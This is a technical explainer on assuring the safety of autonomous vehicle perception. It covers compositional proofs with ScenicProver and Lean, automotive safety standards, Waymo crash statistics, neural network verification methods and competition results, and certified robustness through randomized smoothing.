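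The researchers assumed that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median of the radar, laser and camera readings must also be accurate to within 0.1 m. Suppose the true distance is 20 m, the radar reads 20.05, the laser 19.93 and the camera 31. The median is 20.05. If the camera read 3 instead, the median would be 19.93. Whatever the camera reads, the median never falls outside the range between the radar and laser readings, so the proof needs no assumption about the camera.

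These conditions covered 35% of the scenes, and the researchers used the whole simulation budget on the other 65%. After 8 hours, the bound for the perception contract over all scenes was 95.59%. They assumed, without testing, that the brakes meet their contract at least 99% of the time. The combined bound is therefore $95.59 + 99 - 100 = 94.59\%$, at 99.8% confidence. The baseline, which the paper describes as testing the system as a monolith, reached 91.55% in the same time and at the same confidence, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

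According to the paper's appendix, the baseline tested the same 0.1 m perception contract over all scenes and then subtracted the same 1% for the brakes. The comparison therefore left out a direct test of the 5 m requirement, which might have given a higher bound than either method, because an estimate can be off by 20 cm without the car coming within 5 m of the one ahead.

The run counts also raise doubt about whether the sensor specification assumed by the proof held in the simulator. In the scenes that the proof did not cover, 197 of 3,643 completed runs (5.4%) broke the perception contract. If the covered scenes never broke it, the rate over all scenes should be about $0.65 \times 5.4\% = 3.5\%$. The baseline, which drew its scenes from the same Scenic program, had 220 failures in 3,594 completed runs (6.1%), and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Perhaps the simulated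 radar or laser sometimes broke the specification, though the two series of tests may have differed in some other way. If the specification did fail, the extra three percentage points depend on an assumption that is false even in the study's own simulator.

The study's simulated camera reported the true distance plus a small amount of random noise, so the study did not test a neural network. A real network can miss a car, and its errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, unlike independent noise. The 94.59% figure is therefore not evidence about a real network, although the method could accommodate one because it can treat components as black boxes if necessary.

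### The drone, and proofs written by an AI

The second case study is a drone that must fly along a wall in wind and stay more than 1 m from both the wall and the floor. It must also keep approaching each surface while far from it. It estimates its position by satellite and by visual-inertial odometry, which tracks movement with a camera and motion sensors. As with the braking system, the simulation adds errors to the true position instead of running a perception network.

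The researchers assumed that both estimates are accurate to within 0.3 m under good satellite reception and horizontal wind of up to 6 m/s. They also assumed limits on how far the drone's movement departs from its commands in moderate wind. Together these conditions covered 53% of the scenes. After 8 hours, the bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole drone. Both bounds have 99.9% confidence.

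This baseline tested the final requirement directly. Neither method found a failure. The baseline completed 1,752 runs, which gives a lower bound on the success rate of $0.001^{1/1752} = 99.61\%$. The combined method completed 1,738 runs and also counted 1,980 scenes that the proof covered, so its 3,718 passes give a bound of $0.001^{1/3718} = 99.81\%$. The possible failure rate is therefore about half as large for the same computing time, but this gain depends entirely on the assumed specifications.

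The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, an AI system, Claude Code, wrote them in a few minutes, although the two studies are of similar complexity. Nobody has to trust the AI, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts and Lean checks each proof. Automating the proofs removes much of the labour that has kept formal proof out of ordinary engineering. People must still choose the right contracts and justify the assumptions, and a proof checker cannot help with either. *ScenicProver* also leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work, and that gap was large in the track tests at GoMentum Station.

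### Assurance cases and the standards that ask for them

ScenicProver prints its result as a tree, with the claim about the whole system at the top and the supporting proofs, tests and assumptions below it. This tree is a small assurance case, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) describes as an argument for a claim, based on evidence and set in a stated context, that other people can audit. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that a system is safe. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a goal into smaller goals until each one is supported by a piece of evidence.

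The same paper separates the argument that risk is low from the argument for trusting that first argument. A proof that a sign classifier is robust on certain images would belong to the first. The reasons for thinking those images resemble what the car will meet would belong to the second, and are usually much harder to supply.

Four documents set out what car makers should argue. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software bugs. It requires a safety case but does not address whether the function is safe when everything works as intended. ISO 21448 covers that problem, since a camera network can work as built and still misread a sign. One example in the standard is an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway (ISO, 2022).

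ISO 21448 provides a general framework for the argument. The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which it may derive from traffic statistics. It then sets a validation target to show that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The zero-failure formula is one way to calculate the target from the criterion. The manufacturer must also evaluate the remaining risk from scenarios that nobody has identified yet, which no list of test cases can fully cover.

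ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. Instead, it helps developers build an assurance argument for their own project and covers periodically re-evaluating that argument once the vehicle is in use. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person. Component contracts are an attempt to do it, though so far on much simpler systems.

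The fourth document, UL 4600 (*Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), deals with vehicles that operate without human supervision. It covers both building and evaluating the safety argument, but Loba, Salem and colleagues point out that it gives criteria for judging a safety case and no process for constructing one.

The order in which a team develops its safety argument and gathers its evidence also matters. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2025) cites a criticism that companies can read ISO 26262 as leaving the argument until just before release, whereas UL 4600 can be read as building the product around it. A team that gathers evidence first tends to build its argument from whatever evidence it has. This is tempting with neural-network certificates because proving robustness to small pixel changes is far easier than showing that those changes are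 the ones that endanger the car. International regulation now requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles.

ISO is revising its three documents. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The successor to the 2022 edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was still a working draft in July. In February, ISO marked the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. UL 4600 is in its third edition, which added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

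### Evidence from driven miles

Operators of driverless cars publish crash rates from real driving, which are a very different kind of evidence from proofs and simulation tests. On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported on more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with its benchmark for human drivers, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars were in roughly 185 and that human drivers would have been in about 1,025.

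These numbers reflect the real cameras, networks, weather and mistakes by other people that the simulated studies leave out. They don't depend on an assumed sensor specification or distribution of scenes. They are much stronger evidence than any existing formal guarantee about whether these cars have injured fewer people in these cities.

Waymo's driving data cannot replace a safety argument made before release, because the miles accumulate only once the cars are on the road. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and assesses readiness separately. The miles come from a series of software versions, and a new version may behave differently. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

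The rates of very rare events are hard to measure even at this scale. By the same reasoning as for simulated runs, 270 million miles without a fatal crash would show, at 95% confidence, only that the fatal crash rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is close to the average death rate for all driving in the United States.

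## Computing guaranteed output bounds under pixel noise

The braking proof in ScenicProver assumed a certain level of sensor accuracy. For a camera network, engineers can compute some output bounds, but only for inputs near a particular image. They usually start with pixel noise, modeled as an $L_\infty$ ball around the image in which each pixel value may change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. To certify the classification, the verifier must prove a positive lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each rival.

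Most image classifiers alternate between computing weighted sums $z = Wx + b$ and passing each sum through an activation function, most often $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but bounding the whole network's output is difficult because the ReLU bends at zero.

A toy network with two pixels is enough to show the main methods. Let its margin be

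$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and take the image $(0.5,\, 1)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The first pixel then lies between −0.1 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 1.6. (Networks usually rescale pixel values, so negative ones are normal.) At the image itself the margin is 1.5. The verifier has to determine whether it stays positive over the whole square.

### Intervals

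Interval propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. If $W^+$ holds the positive weights of a layer and $W^-$ the negative ones, the limits on its sums are

$$\underline z = W^+ \underline x + W^- \overline x + b, \qquad \overline z = W^+ \overline x + W^- \underline x + b,$$

and a ReLU turns the interval $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\, \max(0,u)]$. This costs about as much as running the network twice.

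In the toy network, $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[0.3,\, 2.7]$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-1.7,\, 0.7]$. After the ReLUs, the intervals are $[0.3,\, 2.7]$ and $[0,\, 0.7]$, so the margin is at least $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. Because this lower bound is negative, the verifier can only return "unknown".

The bound is too pessimistic because it combines a sum of 0.3, which occurs only when $x_1 = -0.1$, with a difference of 0.7, which occurs only when $x_1 = 1.1$. Interval arithmetic does not track that both units depend on the same pixel, and in a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer.

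### Straight lines around the ReLU

Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. If a unit's input is always positive, its ReLU does nothing, and if the input is always negative, the output is zero. Only a unit whose input can have either sign, called unstable, needs an approximation. For $l < 0 < u$, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

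The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid.

In the toy network, $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so its ReLU drops out. The unit $x_1 - x_2$ is unstable, and because the margin subtracts it, a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line:

$$m(x) \ge x_1 + x_2 - \frac{0.7}{2.4}(x_1 - x_2 + 1.7) \approx 0.708\,x_1 + 1.292\,x_2 - 0.496.$$

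A linear function $a^\top x + c$ has an exact minimum over an $L_p$ ball, namely

$$a^\top x_0 + c - \varepsilon \|a\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

For $p = \infty$, the last norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, here 2. The function equals 1.15 at the original image, so the bound is $1.15 - 0.6 \times 2 = -0.05$. This is much tighter than −0.4, but it is still negative and so not a proof. The function reaches its minimum at $(-0.1,\, 0.4)$, where $x_1 - x_2$ is −0.5 and the real unit outputs zero. The upper line gives 0.35 there, and this error alone makes the bound negative.

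In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU with one of its two bounding lines, depending on the sign of its weight, and repeats this until only pixels remain. It also needs limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, which it can get by running the same procedure on that unit. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as CROWN and extended it to curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. On one processor core, CROWN computed a bound for a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute.

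CROWN sets the lower slopes by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN tunes them by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. If the toy margin added the second ReLU instead of subtracting it, a slope of 1 would give a bound of −0.2 and a slope of 0 would give 0.3. Every slope in the range is valid, so the tuning can stop at any time and the result will still be sound.

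The coefficients also show how much each pixel can lower the bound. In the toy example, $x_1$ can lower it by 0.425 and $x_2$ by 0.775. The bound stays positive if only one of them can change, but not if both can. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such contributions to find large groups of pixels that can vary together without changing the classification. Keeping the remaining pixels fixed is enough to guarantee the classification, so they give an engineer some idea of what it depends on.

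### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting an unstable unit into its two cases. If $x_1 - x_2 < 0$, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.3. If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, the margin is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.8. Every image in the square falls into one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.3 everywhere and the toy classifier is robust. The bound is exact because the margin equals 0.3 at $(-0.1,\, 0.4)$.

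A real network may have thousands of unstable units. The verifier splits one, bounds both cases, discards any case with a positive lower bound and splits the rest on another unit. The choice of unit matters a great deal, so verifiers estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and some test the few most promising candidates before choosing. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the cases so far is still valid.

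Plain CROWN does not make full use of a split. It knows that the chosen ReLU is now on or off, but it still minimises over the whole ball, including images that do not belong to the case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed this with an additional multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ for each split. Suppose a deeper layer needs the minimum of $x_1 + x_2$ in the case $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$. Over the whole square it is 0.3, at a corner outside the case. Inside the case, subtracting a multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ can only lower the value, so

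$$x_1 + x_2 \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is $2x_2$, whose minimum over the square is 0.8, the correct answer for this case. The verifier tunes both $\beta$ and the slopes by gradient ascent. Earlier branch-and-bound tools handled splits with linear programming, which is hard to run on graphics processors. β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than these tools on a common set of test problems. The combined tool is called α,β-CROWN.

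### Exact methods and their cost

Exact verifiers describe the network without approximation and ask a general-purpose solver for an image in the ball with a margin of zero or less. If the solver shows that none exists, the classifier is robust. In mixed-integer programming, each unstable ReLU with input $z$ and output $\hat z$ gets a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$\hat z \ge 0, \quad \hat z \ge z, \quad \hat z \le u\,\delta, \quad \hat z \le z - l(1 - \delta).$$

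Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $\hat z = z$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $\hat z = 0$. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the upper line above together with $\hat z \ge 0$ and $\hat z \ge z$. Solvers can therefore use this linear relaxation to discard many combinations early.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead treat each ReLU as a logical choice between "on" and "off", and combine a search over these choices with arithmetic on the resulting linear equations. When a combination proves impossible, a solver such as NeuralSAT records the reason and avoids every other combination that would fail for the same reason.

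Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems that show how logic puzzles can be turned into networks. Each problem encodes a puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables as a network with one hidden layer, so finding a counterexample solves the puzzle.

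With $n$ unstable units there are up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, about a million for 20 units and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300. Larger networks usually have more unstable units. Increasing $\varepsilon$ usually adds more too, because wider intervals are more likely to include zero. A network that is easy to verify at one noise level can therefore be infeasible to verify at a slightly higher one.

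NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and verifiers have become much faster in practice. Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, could take several hours on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 units. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems about networks of this type within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

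Training strongly affects how hard a network is to verify. Adversarial training searches for a harmful alteration of each training image and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. This makes attacks less successful but does little to make robustness easier to prove. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 88.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ it withstood a strong attack on 72.4%. However, the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

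Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective. The simplest version computes an interval bound on each margin and uses these worst-case values to calculate the loss. This pushes the network towards weights for which the intervals are reasonably tight. Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds usually gives worse results. One explanation is that they make the objective less smooth and so harder to optimise.

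Intervals alone cost a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix the two approaches. Melis and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{interval}}.$$

The first term measures how far the new network's class probabilities on the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ are from those of an adversarially trained teacher network on the clean image, and the second is the interval penalty. As $\lambda$ decreased from 0.05 on a harder set of images, ordinary accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

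Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The strongest recent results are for small images:

| Test images | $\varepsilon$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | Melis and colleagues | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 98.9% | 94.0% |
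| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Competition network | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | Competition network | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1% | 28.2% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two brightness levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Even so, about a third of CIFAR-10 images lack a certificate. Ordinary accuracy was also 9 percentage points lower than the teachers' at 2/255 and 20 points lower at 8/255. Few car makers would accept this loss of accuracy for a guarantee against such small changes.

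Some images lack certificates because the verifier ran out of time. Ladner and colleagues list a wider version of the competition network with higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%) at 2/255. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the wider network's test images, so that network could be the more robust of the two.

SortNet takes a different approach, building a limit on how much the output can change into the network itself. Each layer is "1-Lipschitz", meaning it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so one ordinary run of the network is enough for a certificate. With $L_2$ distances, for example, moving the input by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot change the answer if the top score leads the next by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes such methods as the undisputed leaders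 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

They also scale well. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to networks with billions of parameters. The largest $L_2$ radius it reports for CIFAR-10 is 108/255. At that radius, the best certified accuracy in its comparison is 49.0%, from an older network. The radius allows one colour value to change by 108 levels, or all 3,072 values by just under two levels each, so this accuracy is not comparable with the $L_\infty$ results in the table.

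### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. It has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, including one on traffic signs.

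α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems by either a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck was close behind with 2,279 points, followed by PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Vibecheck is remarkable because Claude Code wrote it in two months, under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. It combines several known techniques, including tuned linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors.

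The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the image problems show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |

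VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014 with 150,528 input values. Some of its verification problems let only one pixel vary, which helps explain why a network this large is manageable. Vision transformers are harder to verify for their size because they multiply computed values together and use other functions that straight lines fit less well than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, far fewer than those in ordinary use.

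These rates do not describe the networks as a whole, because the ResNet and transformer problems exclude images that basic CROWN-style methods could already prove robust. The remaining images are harder than average. For object detection, the competition used a cut-down version of YOLOv2 that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring that at least one predicted box still identifies the object. An image from a driving camera may have more than 200 times as many pixels.

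A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool. This result may be correct, but the competition is not enough to confirm it. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the problems would rarely expose a verifier that wrongly answered "robust".

### Errors that a proof can miss

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the main track, Vibecheck and PyRAT had no penalties, α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had 94. Tools are also penalised for counterexamples that fail the organisers' check, so not every penalty indicates a false proof. To catch false proofs, the competition includes a set of problems with counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof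 that a separate program can check, much as Lean checks ScenicProver's proofs. Such checks would matter even more for verifiers written largely by AI.

A correct proof may still not apply to the network in the car. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, computed from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The order in which a network adds its terms can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images it handles at once.

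*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, on networks deliberately altered to be sensitive to numerical precision and the order of operations. Every verifier failed in at least one case, certifying a network that behaved differently when the precision or order changed. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this, because it only ensures correct bounds for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

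Rounding errors are usually tiny in a network that nobody has tampered with, and a certified margin of 0.3 would normally leave ample room for them. Requiring the margin to exceed some small threshold is therefore a sensible precaution, but it is not a guarantee, because an attacker can alter a network to make the discrepancy as large as they want. This is a concern for a manufacturer that buys its perception network from a supplier.

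Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could give a valid guarantee for the deployed network if the car's computer always performed operations in the same order and the verifier matched that order and precision exactly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) points to another option, quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. The proof must then be about the quantized network, because a certificate for the original does not automatically apply to it.

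## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Bound propagation works through a network layer by layer, so it gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority determines how far the image can change before the vote could flip. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the formula that most later work uses and applied it to ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. At the time, no other certified method could handle images and networks of that size.

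### A vote over noisy copies

Call the original network $f$ the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the class that $f$ is most likely to output when the image is noisy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Every colour value receives its own random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. A first batch of 100 noisy copies identifies the likely winner. A second batch, usually of 100,000, gives a Clopper–Pearson lower bound $p_A$ on the winner's probability. If this bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains, which means that it returns neither a class nor a radius. Otherwise it certifies that $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an $L_2$ distance of

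$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other class and can be set to $1 - p_A$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the network outputs "stop sign" for 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies of a 32 by 32 colour image. At 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is about 0.99, so $p_B$ is about 0.01. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.33 and −2.33, and $R$ is about 0.58. This radius allows all 3,072 colour values in the image to change by 2.7 brightness levels each, out of 255, or one value alone to change by 148 levels.

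Spread evenly over a camera image with 1.8 million colour values, a radius of 0.58 would change each value by only a ninth of a brightness level. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter and leaves a large sign readable, so $\sigma$ can be about four times as high. The radius then grows in proportion to the width of the image, and the evenly spread change to each value stays roughly the same.

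### Why the radius holds

Suppose someone alters the image $x$ by $\delta$. We know only that $f$ outputs "stop sign" on at least 99% of noisy copies of $x$, which is true of many classifiers. The proof uses the worst of these, the one that outputs "stop sign" least often on noisy copies of $x + \delta$.

This worst case is a very simple classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It outputs "stop sign" on the near side and something else beyond. If 99% of the cloud lies on the near side, the boundary must be $2.33\sigma$ from the centre. Moving the image towards it reduces the share, which is therefore always at least

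$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a change of 0.25, this is $\Phi(1.33)$, or about 91%. It falls to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. The distance to that point, $2.33 \times 0.25 = 0.58$, is the certified radius. No method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier would be a counterexample.

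### What the car would have to run

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The base network $f$ may misclassify the altered image, or even the original, without affecting the vote, because any single image has zero probability under continuous noise. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, also notes that smoothing creates a new classifier and certifies that one. For the guarantee to hold in the car, a manufacturer that certifies $g$ in the laboratory must also install $g$, which means running the vote on every frame.

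Noise also destroys detail, so $g$ tends to be less accurate. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues got 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over such an image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by about a third of a brightness level. With $\sigma = 1$, they could certify a radius of 3 for 12% of images, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. These results required training the base network on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained only on clean images.

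Unlike a bound from interval arithmetic, each certificate can be wrong because of an unlucky draw of noise. Cohen and colleagues limit this probability to 0.1%. A car that certified ten frames a second would produce 36,000 certificates an hour, and the limit would allow an average of 36 wrong ones. When the network gives every noisy copy the same label, reducing the limit to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies for the same radius. The limit covers only errors from the random draw of noise, not how often the network misclassifies images from the road.

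The number of copies also limits the radius. If all $n$ copies agree, $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, by the same zero-failure formula that applies to simulated drives. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and only $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

Processing those 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 1.5 km. That is acceptable for certifying a test set in advance but far too slow for certifying the current frame. Taking the vote without computing a radius is much faster and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, or 2 m of travel.

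With so few copies, though, the procedure abstained on 12% of test images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000. An attacker can make abstention far more common by moving the input to just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. There $g$ still returns the right answer, but a small sample cannot establish it. The planner would need a safe response to abstention, and the certificate does not provide one.

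### Replacing the noisy copies

Several 2026 methods avoid most of the network calls, but each gives up part of the guarantee. Lin and colleagues treat most of the network as linear near the image and calculate how pixel noise would spread the class scores. They sample from an approximate distribution of class probabilities without further network calls. Their method ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on two small low-power computers, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

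Lin and colleagues present the result as a formal guarantee and give a theoretical justification. However, their confidence bound covers the draws from the approximate distribution, not the error in the linear approximation, which is accurate only for small noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a 32 by 32 colour image, the smoothing noise has a typical $L_2$ length of about 14, which is 24 times the certified radius in the example above. If the network is strongly nonlinear within that distance, the calculated radius could be too large.

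*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote counts and uses a separate set of images to calibrate a cautious lower bound, so one run replaces thousands. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also reduces certification to a single run, but acknowledges that this replaces a sound certificate for each image with a limit on the average error rate. Such limits assume that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which would not be true for a car calibrated in summer and driven in snow.

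### Random transformations

Adding 0.2 to every colour value of a 32 by 32 image brightens it moderately but moves it an $L_2$ distance of 11, about 19 times the radius in the example. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) therefore randomises the transformation itself. To certify against brightness changes, its smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over copies of the image with random brightness shifts. The same formula then gives a radius in units of brightness. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a 99% majority, every shift of up to 0.47, nearly half the full range, leaves the answer unchanged. The radius can be this large because only one number varies instead of 3,072.

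This works because brightness changes compose exactly. If an attacker shifts the image by $\alpha$ and the smoothing shifts it by $\beta$, the result is the original image shifted by $\alpha + \beta$. Li and colleagues call a transformation $\phi$ resolvable if two applications always amount to one:

$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta) = \phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta)).$$

Gaussian blur is resolvable, since its squared radii add up. So is moving the image sideways if mirrored pixels fill the gap at the edge. Changes of brightness and contrast together are resolvable too, but their parameters do not simply add, so they need a different radius formula. The choice of noise also matters. Blur can only be positive, and exponential noise then gives a larger radius than Gaussian noise for the same majority. (A real camera breaks the rule for brightness when it saturates, because darkening an overexposed patch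 does not bring its detail back.)

Image rotations do not compose exactly. Turning an image by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30° once, because each turn interpolates between pixels. Li and colleagues handle this by rotating the image to many closely spaced angles and certifying each rotated copy with ordinary pixel noise. Let $R$ be the smallest certified radius among these copies, and let $M$ be the largest $L_2$ distance from any rotated image in the range to its nearest copy. If $M < R$, every rotated image in the range lies inside a certified ball.

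The method bounds $M$ by measuring distances on a finer grid of angles and adding a limit on how much the distance can change between grid points. For CIFAR-10, with 556 main angles, this took less than 2 seconds per image, and the result can be reused for any network. Voting takes the most computation. Ten thousand noisy copies at each angle would require about 5.6 million network calls per image, so the method stops sampling at an angle once $R$ clearly exceeds $M$, and stops processing the image at the first failure. Later researchers have also applied smoothing to camera movement.

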